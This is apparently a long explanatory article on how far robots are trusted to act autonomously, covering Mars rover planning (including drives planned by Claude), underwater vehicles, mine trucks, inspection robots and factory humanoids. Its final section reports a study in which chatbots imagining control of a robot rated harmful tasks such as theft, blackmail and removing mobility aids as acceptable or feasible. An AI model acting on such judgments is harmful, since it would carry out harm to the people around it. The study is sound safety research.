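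One was backtracking. The planner places activities one at a time and doesn't move one to make room for another. Suppose the rover is free from 2 to 4 p.m., and a panorama and a weather measurement each take an hour. The panorama can go in either hour, but the measurement has to start at 2 p.m. If the planner places the panorama first, it may put it at 2 p.m. and then drop the measurement. A planner that backtracked would move the panorama to 3 p.m. and fit in both.

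But backtracking can take a very long time. With 15 activities and ten possible start times for each, there are 10^15 combinations, whereas a planner that never backtracks tries at most 150 placements. Operators who know the order can also anticipate the problem and put the weather measurement first. The Remote Agent's backtracking, by contrast, had worried its developers in flight.

The developers also replaced a calculation for the heaters. If heating starts at time s and takes p(s) minutes, an activity can begin at

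t = s + p(s)

The planner is given the activity's start time and must find s, the time to start heating. But the heating time, p, depends on s, because heating takes longer in the cold of the morning. A root-finding routine can solve this by guessing a value and improving it, but engineers can't always predict how many guesses it will need, so the team used a table instead. For example, if heating takes 60 minutes from 9:00, 48 from 9:30 and 40 from 10:00, the motor will be ready at 10:00, 10:18 or 10:40. For an activity at 10:30, the planner picks 9:30, the latest start in the table that is early enough, and keeps the motor warm for the extra 12 minutes. This may waste a little heat, but looking up an entry always takes the same time.

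That helped the team show that the whole planner must finish. They checked that every part of the algorithm does a limited amount of work, and derived a formula for the running time. The formula's fastest-growing term rises with the cube of the number of activities, so doubling the activities could make the planner take up to eight times as long.

The team built a working model of a third idea, a commit window of adjustable length, before rejecting it. While the planner computes, the rover keeps following the old schedule, so the planner mustn't change anything due to start before it finishes. The commit window is this protected period. If planning might take five minutes, the window has to last five minutes, even though the planner may need only one when few activities remain. The developers could predict the planner's running time well enough to adjust the window, but they kept it fixed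 because they decided that the gain didn't justify the extra code and testing. When the planner finishes early, a simpler part of the software can bring the next activity forward, which recovers some of the lost time.

### Trials and training

The planner still branches in too many ways for anyone to test every outcome. The team mostly tested the planner's individual functions, then converted command sequences that Perseverance had already carried out into plans for the new software. The team had hundreds of these sequences and about 500 sols of experience running the rover. The Remote Agent's developers had nothing comparable for their new spacecraft.

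| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July and November 2022 | Trials of planner operations on the rover's double on Earth |
| February to May 2023 | Weekly walkthroughs of the science work |
| May to July 2023 | Three short trials of basic functions on Mars |
| August 2023 | Final readiness test on the double |
| 5 October 2023 | Start of regular use |

More than 150 staff completed a seven-session course, with over ten hours of material, before the planner took over. They needed it because the planner changed their work. It removes much of the slack that command sequences left between activities, so a long observation could delay a drive until it was too late to start. Operators now have to protect the drive by setting a time at which earlier activities must stop.

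### Two years of planner operations

By 25 September 2025 the planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 sols. It had made or revised its schedule 10,688 times, about 16 times a sol, and run 11,864 activities. During that time the rover drove 17.4 kilometres and took eight rock cores. The team went back to the old method only around solar conjunction, when the Sun blocks communication with Mars, and never because of an anomaly.

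These figures come from the planner's developers, and Chien reported "very few anomalies" without giving a count. Returning to the old method is a drastic step, so many smaller failures could have occurred without prompting one. Still, if the plans were independent and reasonably alike, 384 plans without such a return give 95% confidence that the true rate is below about one in 130 plans. At that upper limit, the team would have to return to the old method about once every 220 sols, which would be tolerable for a rover that can wait while its operators write a sequence.

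The benefits are harder to measure, because there is no identical rover without the planner for comparison. Operators can add optional activities that run only if the rover has energy and time to spare. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, 96% of these ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the planned activities. Chien thinks the planner helps more by leaving the battery fuller, so the team can avoid spending whole sols on recharging. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (October 2026) reported on a paper that put the gain in scientific productivity at more than 10%.

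The rover's best-known sample came from a rock that may preserve signs of ancient microbes. Scientists chose the rock, and the rover collected the sample while following a schedule made by its planner. The planner affected when the work happened and how much energy it used, so it contributed to the efficiency of the work but not to the discovery.

### Routes written by Claude

In December 2025 JPL tried using AI to choose the waypoints, a job that people on Earth had always done. It used Claude, a general-purpose AI model made by Anthropic, to plan two drives near the crater's rim. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

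JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and lessons from years of driving. Claude analysed orbital images and slope data, and identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. It then built a route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's special-purpose language, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*.

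The engineers made what Anthropic calls minor changes to Claude's route. The drivers divided one stretch more finely than Claude had, because pictures taken from the ground showed them more of the rippled sand bordering a narrow passage. Claude had worked without those pictures. This seems to conflict with JPL's statement that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners. Before sending the commands, the engineers also ran them through a simulated copy of the rover and checked over 500,000 variables.

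On Mars, the rover still steered around obstacles between the waypoints. JPL's map of the second drive shows separate lines for the planned route and the one the rover took. An error in a waypoint could have done damage only if the engineers, the simulation and ENav had all failed to catch or correct it. These safeguards made the trial reasonably safe, but they also make it hard to tell how good Claude's routes were on their own. The engineers estimate, from two drives, that the method will halve route-planning time.

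As of late October 2026, JPL doesn't seem to have announced another drive planned by Claude. In August, *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) reported that NASA was still testing AI as a way to prepare routes.

### Less bounded autonomy

These systems won acceptance largely because people could predict the consequences of a mistake. A poor choice by AEGIS wastes a measurement, an overly cautious ENav stops the rover short, and a bad schedule usually loses part of a sol. Perseverance could also do its job before the planner was ready, so the team had two and a half years after landing to finish testing the planner. Deep Space 1's managers, by contrast, had to decide before launch whether to rely on the Remote Agent.

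The tilt limit was stricter than it needed to be, and the planner's gains came seven years after work on it began. Both facts support the view that NASA is too cautious. The record gives much weaker support for autonomy in places where a robot can't park, such as under an ice shelf or during a landing. ENav has driven more than 30 kilometres, but on a planet where the obstacles stay still and the rover can nearly always stop.

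Perseverance also has not tested software that can set its own goals. Suppose AEGIS could request a detour to an unusual rock, the planner could cancel other work to make time, and ENav could choose the route. Even if each program worked exactly as it does now, the rover could spend a week on the wrong rock or arrive somewhere its operators would never have sent it. The closest the planner comes to setting a goal is deciding whether the rover has enough energy for an optional activity from a list that people wrote.

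## Underwater, mining and disaster robots

An underwater vehicle can't wait in place for instructions as a Mars rover can, because it drifts with the current when its motor stops. Radio and satellite positioning barely work below the surface, so for hours at a time people may be unable to locate the vehicle or correct it. These conditions seem a good reason to let the vehicle make its own decisions, but *On Mixed-Initiative Planning and Control for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Chrpa, Pinto and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual practice as an operator choosing a sequence of waypoints before the mission. Most autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs) have therefore been closer to automation than to autonomy.

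The alternative is adaptive mission planning, in which a vehicle changes its survey plan during a mission in response to what it measures. A vehicle looking for a chemical leak might normally cover the area in parallel lines. With adaptive planning, it could turn towards the strongest readings and use its battery there.

### What 25 specialists thought the obstacle was

In *The Role of adaptive mission planning and control* (2012), Brito, Bose and colleagues called the use of such planning "still in its infancy" and drew on nine experts to investigate what was holding it back. They then put the question to 25 experts in an online survey that began in October 2012, and published the results in 2018. Twelve of the 25 worked for research laboratories, and most of the others for companies or government institutions. The 25 experts averaged nine and a half years of experience.

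The researchers used a probability tree, which breaks a broad explanation into narrower ones. Each expert divided 100% of his or her confidence among five possible causes, and then divided three of those causes further. Multiplying the numbers along a branch gives the confidence in the root cause at its end. For example, an expert who gives 40% to uncertainty about the vehicle's behaviour, and blames 60% of that on too few demonstrations, has put 24% on too few demonstrations. These are the averages for all 25:

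| Main cause | Confidence | Root causes |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the vehicle's behaviour | 37.3% | Too few demonstration trials (23.7%), no risk assessment documents (7.4%), no probabilities for the risks (6.2%) |
| Technology not understood | 22.9% | Too complex (12.4%), badly explained (5.8%), not publicised widely enough (4.8%) |
| Benefits not significant | 18.1% | Not divided |
| Technology too expensive | 16.0% | No set development process (8.2%), unclear development costs (7.8%) |
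| Legal uncertainty | 5.8% | Not divided |

Fourteen of the 25 experts put uncertainty about the vehicle's behaviour first. One wrote that "by far the biggest issue is trust". Another said that operators are reluctant to share their waters with a vehicle whose location and purpose they don't know. An expert who develops adaptive software explained that if scientists need a map and a pre-planned survey will produce one, they have little reason to risk the map on software that might do something else, especially with a ship waiting at great expense.

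The ranking of root causes depends partly on how the researchers divided them in the tree. Insignificant benefits ranked second, above every cause related to poor understanding, but only because the researchers treated insignificant benefits as a single cause and split poor understanding into three.

People in different jobs also gave different answers:

| Root cause | Managers | Engineers | Technologists | Researchers |
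|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few demonstration trials | 23.8% | 42.3% | 21.1% | 19.5% |
| Benefits not significant | 16.0% | 16.3% | 26.7% | 5.0% |
| Technology too complex | 6.9% | 11.9% | 11.3% | 28.9% |
| Legal uncertainty | 11.0% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 3.0% |

The engineers mostly wanted to see the software work. Technologists doubted that it was worth having, and one of them estimated that at least 75% of dives were standard mapping patterns that would gain little from it. Researchers, several of whom build such systems, thought the benefits were clear and the mathematics was the problem. Each group had only four or five members, too few to conclude that the developers had misjudged their customers. For example, one researcher assigned 100% of his or her confidence to poor understanding, which accounted for 20 of the 48 percentage points that the group gave to that cause.

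The researchers reported that several differences between jobs were statistically significant. However, their test seems to count each percentage point of confidence as a separate person's answer, which would make four or five opinions look like far more evidence than they are.

The survey has other limits. The answers are 14 years old, and they are opinions about why other people made decisions, not observations of the decisions. The tree also treats its causes as mutually exclusive, but a lack of trials could leave operators both uncertain about the vehicle and unconvinced of the benefits. None of the experts was a lawyer, which may be why legal uncertainty came last. The researchers concluded that they could not identify a single cause. Their result on trials is still plausible. Operators won't use the software until others have used it, a problem that is also familiar from space missions.

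### Software that was ready but hardly used

The researchers also collected cases of teams that had adaptive software but mostly left it off. In one project in the Atlantic, an AUV with an echosounder could detect squid and change course to follow them. The software was fully operational on one dive out of 50 missions. A scientist on the project blamed the funding agencies, which wanted the vehicle to collect as much data as possible and were slow to pay for autonomy.

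An Australian team developed adaptive planning for Sirius, an AUV that photographs the seabed, but tested it only offline. A scientist who worked on it said the sponsors were happy with a regular grid of pictures. Ship time for engineering tests was rare, and nobody wanted to send the vehicle "on an unknown path" while collecting data for someone else. The time saved would also have been a small part of the voyage. If a ship is away for ten days and the AUV spends 30 hours of that in the water, software that shortens the dives by a fifth saves six hours, or 2.5% of the voyage. Under the break-even calculation for space missions, such a small gain would justify only a very small added risk of losing the vehicle.

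These scientists gave more weight to funding and modest benefits than the survey's respondents did, and less to fear of the vehicle's behaviour. Their accounts are valuable because they had watched actual decisions, but there were only a few of these scientists.

Other teams did switch the software on. In January 2008 the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute sent its Dorado AUV into Monterey Canyon with a planner adapted from NASA software. The vehicle searched for thin, cloudy layers of water whose depth kept changing. It estimated the chance that it was inside one, opened its samplers when the chance was high enough, and changed its course and depth to sample more of them. With a fixed plan, the team would have had to guess the depth of the layers beforehand.

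### Adaptive vehicles in 2025 and 2026

Adaptive sampling at sea now works well in research campaigns. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes two vehicles that measured chlorophyll as they moved, built three-dimensional maps of plankton patches, and used the maps to decide where to take samples. It also cautions that a map made this way gives a biased picture of the whole area, which is a scientific concern separate from the risk of losing a vehicle.

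Suppose a patch covers a tenth of the area and has a chlorophyll level of 5, compared with 1 elsewhere. The true average is 1.4, but a vehicle that spends half its time in the patch will record an average of 3. Scientists can correct for this if the vehicle also covered the rest of the area well enough, but they can't go back to sample places it skipped, because the plankton will have moved. A regular grid avoids most of this problem, so a scientist who wants an average has a good reason to prefer it even if the adaptive software is perfectly reliable.

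Much of the newest work has so far been tested only on computers. *Closed-Loop Adaptive Sampling on a Generative Ocean Model* (2026) compares ways of choosing where to measure over 1,800 ten-day runs on reconstructed ocean data. *Autonomous Search for Sparsely Distributed Visual Phenomena through Environmental Context Modeling* (2026) presents a method for finding a particular species on a reef from a single labelled picture. The method searches for the kind of habitat where the species tends to live, and it clearly outperformed a lawnmower pattern.

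Underwater vehicles can behave unpredictably even when given a preset path. In a trial off Barbados, reported in *Informative Path Planning with Guaranteed Estimation Uncertainty* (2026), researchers planned a route on a laptop at the surface and gave it to a six-flippered AUV. The vehicle strayed noticeably from the route because currents were strong and the planning software didn't account for how it turns. Energy also limits these vehicles. According to *Underwater Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Robots* (2026), propulsion, sensors and computing all draw on the same battery, so a detour to something interesting shortens the rest of the mission.

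*Supporting Explainable Planning and Human-Aware Mission Specification for Underwater Robots* (Lindsay, Ramírez-Duque et al., 2025) describes an unfinished tool that is meant to address the lack of understanding that the survey's respondents complained of. The tool helps operators specify a mission, explains the resulting plan and lets them explore alternatives. An explanation given before the dive wouldn't cover choices that the vehicle makes during it.

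### Driverless mine trucks

On land, the largest fleets of driverless heavy vehicles work in open-pit mines. The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu began selling its system in 2008 and put its 1,000th very large driverless truck into service in April 2026, according to Power Progress' *Komatsu reaches autonomous mining milestone* (2026). The Chinese company CiDi had shipped more than 1,900 trucks by August, according to *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales* (Gonzalez, 2026). A few weeks earlier, *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines* (Nordqvist, 2026) put CiDi's fleet at over 1,700 vehicles in about 30 quarries and coal mines, mostly in China. EACON, another supplier, claims 2,500. Together, the three suppliers report about 5,400 vehicles, though they count them differently. The Roy Hill mine in Australia has moved over 500 million tonnes with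 78 converted trucks, its owner and supplier told The Construction Index in *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026).

These trucks are easy to predict because the mine controls their surroundings. Engineers survey the haul roads and load the maps into a central system, which assigns each truck a route. Other vehicles may enter the driverless area only if they carry equipment that reports their position, and staff in a control room watch the traffic. The trucks have little to steer around and don't encounter the public. A truck stops if it meets an unexpected obstacle or loses its connection.

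Mines also introduce the trucks gradually. EACON's *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (2026) describes how the company tested its system at a separate site and prepared the mine before six trucks started hauling without safety drivers. The trucks work only the day shift for now, while staff train for night operations.

The mine's operator carries most of the responsibility. In 2015, Western Australia introduced a code of practice that Engineering News' *WA introduces world's first code of practice for autonomous mining* describes as the first of its kind. WorkSafe WA's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* summarises the code as covering what a mine should consider to demonstrate that its system is safe and performs as designed. Inspectors may refer to an approved code when they order a site to improve or stop work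 (WorkSafe WA, 2025). A separate traffic code also requires the business that runs the mine to draw up a traffic management plan (WorkSafe WA, 2026).

The remaining danger often comes from having people in the driverless area. In August 2014, at a mine in Western Australia, a driverless truck turned at an intersection into the path of a water cart, whose driver was slightly hurt. The truck was following its assigned route, so the control system could predict the turn, but the water cart's driver didn't expect it. Komatsu now also offers driverless water trucks, which, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Mining giant Komatsu reaches 1,000th autonomous haul truck*, improve safety by reducing interactions with manned equipment.

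Site safeguards also need maintenance. In July 2026 the South African company Implats halted its Rustenburg mines after two fatal accidents with underground locomotives. The locomotives had drivers, but they also had sensors that should have cut the power whenever two came close together. In the second accident, one locomotive still hit another that had stopped while a crew dealt with a derailed wagon (Daily Maverick, *Implats suspends Rustenburg operations after two fatal locomotive accidents*, 2026). Investigators had not yet established whether someone had failed to maintain the system or to switch it on properly.

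Mine owners have a strong motive to take drivers out of the pit. Accidents with powered haulage, which includes locomotives and loaders as well as trucks, caused 13 of the 33 deaths in American mines in 2025, according to KGUN 9's *U.S. Department of Labor reports fatality at Morenci mine*. But the suppliers' totals cover trucks and tonnes, not how often driverless trucks hurt people. In everyday work, driverless trucks may be more predictable than human drivers. The chief executive of Barrick, which runs the Nevada mine where Komatsu's 1,000th truck works, credits the system with "more predictable operations". A dispatcher knows which road a driverless truck will take and roughly when it will arrive, which is harder to predict with a tired driver.

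### Inspection robots

Factories, power stations and oil platforms use walking or wheeled robots to read gauges, listen for leaks and photograph hot machinery. The best known is Spot, a four-legged robot from the American company Boston Dynamics. By the company's own count, more than 1,500 Spots were in use by 2024, but many of them do research or police work rather than inspection.

An operator first drives Spot around the site by remote control. The robot records camera images along the way and the task the operator sets at each stop, such as taking a thermal picture of a pump. Afterwards it can walk the same route by itself every night and return to its charging dock. It adjusts its steps to the floor and can go around a small obstacle, but it doesn't choose to investigate a noise behind a door. If something blocks the way completely, it abandons that part of the route and reports the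 failure.

Site staff help the robot by putting up printed markers it can recognise, keeping the route clear, and recording the route again after moving equipment. The manufacturer tells people to stay at least two metres away and never to stand below the robot on stairs, since it could fall on them. The manufacturer is responsible for the robot's design, but the employer that runs the site is normally responsible for how it is used around workers. Missing a gauge usually matters little because the robot will pass it again the next day. A repeated route therefore works well for the owner, though the robot will miss a leak anywhere the route doesn't cover.

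### Disaster and nuclear robots

After an earthquake or an explosion, robots cannot rely on a route recorded in advance, because floors may have collapsed and even a week-old map may be wrong. Most robots at disaster sites are still teleoperated. They usually arrive in small numbers for particular jobs, so there is no fleet to count as there is in mining.

Removing debris from the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan has been slow. Three of its reactors melted down in 2011 and left an estimated 880 tonnes of radioactive debris. The plant's owner, TEPCO, first removed a sample in November 2024, using a long telescopic device that workers controlled remotely. That sample weighed about 0.7 grams, and a second, removed in April 2025, weighed about 0.2 grams. Together they made up roughly a billionth of the debris.

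TEPCO is responsible for the work, under the supervision of Japan's nuclear regulator. It can't make the inside of the reactor orderly, so engineers cleared the opening the device had to pass through and practised on full-size models of the plant. Human control also led to mistakes. The first attempt, in August 2024, stopped before it properly began because workers had got the order of the pipes that push the device wrong.

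A robot that chose its own way through the reactor could get stuck and block the only opening, and nobody could go in to remove it. Teleoperated robots can also get stranded. In October 2011, one called Quince had to stay inside one of the reactor buildings after its communication cable failed.

Robots with more capable autonomy do exist for places like these. In the 2021 final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, teams sent robots into an underground course with tunnels, caves and poor radio contact. Only one person per team could supervise the robots, which did most of the exploring by themselves. The two best teams each found 23 of the 40 hidden props within an hour. This was impressive, but an incident commander deciding whether a collapsed building is empty would need to know how often the robots overlook a person, and a few runs through an artificial course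 can't establish that.

### Fitting the job to the robot

In each of these settings, operators changed the surroundings or the task before they gave a robot more freedom. Mine operators fenced off their roads and put position transmitters on other vehicles. Factory operators put up markers and accepted a fixed route. Chrpa and colleagues took a similar approach when they tested a planner with three AUVs in a Portuguese harbour. They placed the vehicles at known, safe positions in radio contact, and the planner on shore produced scripts that the operator could inspect and simulate before the vehicles ran them. At Fukushima, TEPCO could change little about the surroundings, and people kept control of the robots.

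Mines were private, walled off and full of repetitive work long before anyone automated a truck, which is probably part of the reason autonomy spread there first. But the mines still had to convert equipment and rewrite their traffic rules, and they wouldn't have done so if the trucks could cope with anything.

The sea is a better test of autonomous robots because people can't arrange it to suit them. In 2025 the UK's National Oceanography Centre used planning software to steer three underwater gliders in the North Sea for a total of about three months and 1,000 kilometres. *Online Navigation Planning for Long-term Autonomous Operation of Underwater Gliders* (Darvariu, Reed and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the longest fully autonomous glider campaign so far.

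A glider sinks and rises by changing its buoyancy, and its wings turn part of that motion into forward movement, so it needs no propeller. It surfaces every few hours for five to ten minutes to send data and receive instructions by satellite. Human pilots normally choose those instructions. Piloting accounts for about 18% of the cost of a campaign, and at night no pilot may be available. This project fits the comments of two experts in the 2012 survey. One said that the case for trying autonomy would be strongest in long programmes run from land, and the other suggested that the planner might belong on shore.

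Each time a glider surfaces, the planner simulates thousands of possible dives with different errors in the forecast currents. It then chooses a heading by a vote among eight separate searches. Its choice is hard to predict, but the sea is a larger source of uncertainty. The gliders surfaced on average 1.1 to 1.6 kilometres from the middle of the simulated positions, after dives of only about 3 to 6 kilometres.

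The pilots accepted the planner in stages. At first it sent instructions to a "shadow" glider in software, where pilots could check them. Then pilots copied the approved instructions to the real glider by hand. Next they let the planner steer during working hours, and finally all the time. Even then it could choose only among five or seven headings on a route between two points that scientists had picked. The pilots fixed the depth and dive settings at values they had already tried in the field.

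Two of the gliders worked near a wind farm, where tides were strong, so the team drew a safety boundary around each glider's area. Unlike most geofences, the boundary could take effect only after a glider had crossed it and surfaced. One glider surfaced outside its boundary 27 times, about a fifth of its surfacings, and each time the system aimed it straight back towards the centre. Because of concerns about operating there, the team also kept both gliders on the standard method, which heads directly for the goal, for at least the first two weeks of autonomous control.

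The planner shortened the trip in all nine simulated scenarios, but its results at sea were mixed. It cut the average path of the glider that worked away from the wind farm from 22.6 to 20.5 kilometres, a statistically significant difference. Near the wind farm, one glider averaged 28.9 hours per crossing with the planner and 40.4 without it, while the other averaged 26.8 hours with it and 21.4 without. Neither difference was significant, and some of the runs with and without the planner took place in different weeks, with different currents. The one significant result could also be due to chance. If the team tested three measures on each of three gliders, and the planner made no difference, the chance of at least one such result would be up to about 37%.

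The planner was also more vulnerable to a bad connection. In early trials, about 11% of transfers to the gliders failed, and a glider that gets no new instructions follows its old ones. If those aimed it to one side to allow for a current, it might turn back towards a point it should already have passed. The team sent backup waypoints with every plan so that a glider could carry on for about a day, but a missed message still matters less for a glider that always heads for its goal.

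The North Sea deployment therefore only partly supports the pattern. The operators accepted uncontrolled sea conditions and a planner whose choices they couldn't predict, but they had first reduced the task to picking a heading every few hours. The planner also did not choose what to measure, so the campaign doesn't show whether scientists would trust a vehicle to choose its own survey for months at a time.

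## Robots run by learned models in factories and homes

The North Sea glider pilots let their planner choose among at most seven headings every few hours. A vision-language-action model, the kind of learned policy companies want to use in factories and homes, sets the movement of a robot's arm many times a second. In tests, moving the camera or changing the lighting could sharply reduce such a model's success rate. A factory owner also has to compare a robot run by such a model with an ordinary industrial arm, which repeats one programmed path all day.

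### From an instruction to a movement

Suppose someone tells a robot to put a cup in the sink. A typical vision-language-action model turns the request into movement in four steps.

1. It divides each camera image into small squares and converts each square into a list of numbers describing its contents. An image 224 pixels wide and high, cut into squares of 14 pixels, gives 256 lists.
2. It converts the words of the instruction into lists of the same kind.
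3. A large neural network combines all the lists, often with the current positions of the robot's joints. Developers usually start from a network already trained on pictures and text from the internet, so it can already connect the word "cup" with the squares that show one.
4. The network outputs the next movements, the motors carry them out, and the cycle starts again with new images.

Models differ mostly in the last step. OpenVLA, a freely available model from 2024, outputs seven numbers for each movement: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. It picks each number from 256 levels, much as a language model picks a word. If the levels cover a range of 10 centimetres, they are about 0.4 millimetres apart.

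π0 instead produces 50 movements at once by refining random noise. On a robot that takes 50 commands a second, that is one second of motion, and the robot carries out about half of it before the model processes new images. Someone walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 80 centimetres in that half-second, so the model alone can't be trusted to stop the arm in time.

To train such a model, people usually operate the robot by remote control while a computer records the images, the instruction and the movements. Training then adjusts the network until its output resembles the operators' movements. Some developers add a language model that first writes intermediate steps, such as "pick up the cup" and "turn to the sink". An operator can check those steps before the robot moves, but can't check in advance where the robot will grip the cup.

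A programmed arm moves between positions that an engineer has recorded, typically returning to each within a few hundredths of a millimetre. The part it handles has to be in the same place every time, so engineers build a fixture or conveyor to put it there. If the part is missing, the gripper closes anyway. But because the arm repeats the same motions, an engineer who has watched one cycle can predict nearly everything it will do in later ones.

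### What 99% means on a production line

Suppose a job has 20 steps, such as reaching, gripping, lifting and turning, and a robot completes each step 99% of the time. If the steps are independent and any failure ruins the job, the chance of completing it is

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

The robot therefore fails at nearly one job in five. Small improvements in each step make a large difference:

| Success per step | Success per 20-step job | Expected failures in 5,000 jobs |
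|---|---|---|
| 99% | 81.8% | 910 |
| 99.9% | 98.0% | 99 |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 10 |

To have a 95% chance of completing 5,000 jobs without an error, a factory needs a robot that fails on fewer than about one in two million steps. By the 3/p rule, showing this would take nearly six million steps without a failure. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives the example of a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time. At 10,000 movements a day, it would make 100 mistakes, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital.

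The calculation understates the success rate of a robot that can retry failed steps. If the robot notices and repairs nine out of ten failed steps, only 0.1% of steps end in failure and it completes 98% of jobs. This ability to recover is an advantage of learned control, because a camera can show that a part has slipped. But a second attempt takes time and may hold up the next machine, and a film of oil that caused one slip may well cause another.

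The same arithmetic helps to interpret a result from the California company Figure. In September 2026 it reported that its humanoids, running a model called Helix 2.5, had completed 56% of trials in 30 homes that were new to them. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) says a trial counted only if the robot finished the whole task. A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%. If each task had 20 steps, success per step would be about 89% without that data and 97% with it. That is a large improvement, but a robot needs about 99.95% per step to finish 99% of such tasks.

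Speed matters as well. ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, has used about a dozen Kuavo humanoids for a year to load parts, and City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* compares their pace with the alternatives:

| Who or what loads the part | Time per part | Parts in eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed robotic arm, at its fastest | 10 seconds | 2,880 |
| Skilled worker | 15 seconds | 1,920 |
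| Kuavo humanoid | 35 to 40 seconds | 720 to 823 |

The success rate is above 98%. At 98%, a robot would fail about 15 times a shift, or once every half hour. A failure matters a great deal if the part jams the line, but hardly at all if the part drops back into a bin and the robot picks up another.

A fixed arm is clearly better for a company that makes the same part for years. According to the article, humanoids suit smaller factories that often switch products, because ordinary arms must be adapted again after each change and struggle with soft packages. People still do most of the loading in these factories, so a humanoid would compete with a worker, and the owner would need two or three humanoids to match that worker's output.

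### Humanoids at work in late 2026

Humanoids are still a small part of industrial robotics. Rachman and colleagues estimate that around 5 million industrial robots are in use, most of them single-purpose machines. The market researcher IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*. A Chinese official said China alone produced more than 40,000 over the same period, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*. The higher figure may include unsold robots or use a broader definition of humanoid. Neither figure measures how many of the robots do useful work.

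In one of the best-known factory deployments, a Figure 02 robot worked for 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. Its main job was to place sheet-metal parts in a fixture for welding, a repetitive task done in one place. La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* misidentifies the robot as the newer Figure 03.

Most of the other projects were at an earlier stage:

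- Volvo was training AEON robots, which move on wheels, to place parts in two fixtures at its factory in Ghent. It planned a wider pilot for the first half of 2027, according to eWEEK's *Volvo’s Humanoid Robots Get Their First Factory Assignment Ahead of 2027 Pilot*. The same model had begun production tasks at BMW's Leipzig plant by June 2026, its maker says.
- AGCO, which makes farm machinery, agreed to try Agility Robotics' Digit in Kansas from 2027. Digit will sort and stack parts and put containers into storage, but Under30CEO's *Humanoid Robots Head to the Factory Floor at AGCO* notes that the companies gave no number of robots or contract value.
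- The logistics company GXO planned to use up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo robots over four years, but only if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026).
- Tesla began making its Optimus robot in Fremont, California. Elon Musk said that customers might receive some in 2027, as Owens (2026) reports in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*. This year's robots are staying inside the company for testing and data collection, and Musk named reliability as a central obstacle.

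The buyers made these commitments cautiously, choosing narrow tasks and keeping the option to stop, much as NASA loosened the limits on Perseverance in stages.

### Company figures and missing measurements

Nearly all the performance figures come from the companies that make or use the robots. Even simple specifications can be unclear. Volvo says AEON can carry 10 kilograms, while its maker, Hexagon, lists 15 kilograms for short periods and 8 kilograms continuously.

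The ZhaoFeng figures are also hard to interpret. City News Service gives about 1,000 hours of running time and over 60,000 parts for the year. If the dozen robots ran for 1,000 hours in total, they handled about one part a minute, but each worked for only about 80 hours. If each robot ran for 1,000 hours, it handled only about five parts an hour. Either way, the robots did not work at full pace for close to a year.

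The most useful missing number is the intervention rate, meaning how often a person has to correct, restart or take control of a robot. A robot that completes 98% of its jobs without help is far more autonomous than one that completes 98% with someone stepping in every ten minutes. Figure's account of the BMW project listed zero interventions per shift as a goal but didn't give the actual number. Agility claims more than 65,000 hours of operation for Digit, but its announcement of the AGCO pilot doesn't give an intervention rate either. Video demonstrations can't replace this number because they may leave out failures or hide a remote operator.

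Safety records also depend on whether people were near the robots. A clean record behind a fence shows that the fence worked, but it is little evidence of how the robot would behave beside a person. According to La Opinión, the Figure robot worked alongside human teams at BMW. A photograph in Salvador's article shows safety fencing behind the robot, but the fence may have belonged to other equipment, so it is unclear whether the robot was fenced off. Humanoids still normally worked behind fences or in separate areas in October 2026, when Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expected them to start working without cages within 18 months.

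Agility designed its next robot, Digit 5, to work without a cage. If it detects someone at a distance, it moves aside or stands still. If the person comes very close, it can crouch into a sitting position, because suddenly losing power could make it fall. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reports that the first customers should get access in the first half of 2027, so as of December 2026 there was no record of its use among workers.

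### Language models and harmful instructions

A robot that reliably follows instructions can still do harm if the instructions are harmful. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested whether language models recognise such instructions.

Researchers told four chatbots to imagine controlling a robot that had arms, could speak to people and received accurate descriptions of what its cameras saw. The chatbots then rated a list of tasks that included ordinary ones, such as making coffee, and 31 harmful ones, such as theft, blackmail and taking away people's mobility aids. In one version of the test, the chatbots rated only how feasible each task was. In the other, they also said whether it was acceptable. Each chatbot took each version once.

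The researchers classed a model as unsafe if it made even one mistake of any of three kinds:

| Chatbot, as of December 2023 | Harmful tasks rated acceptable | Harmful tasks rated feasible | Impossible tasks rated feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 | 6 |
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 13 | 4 |

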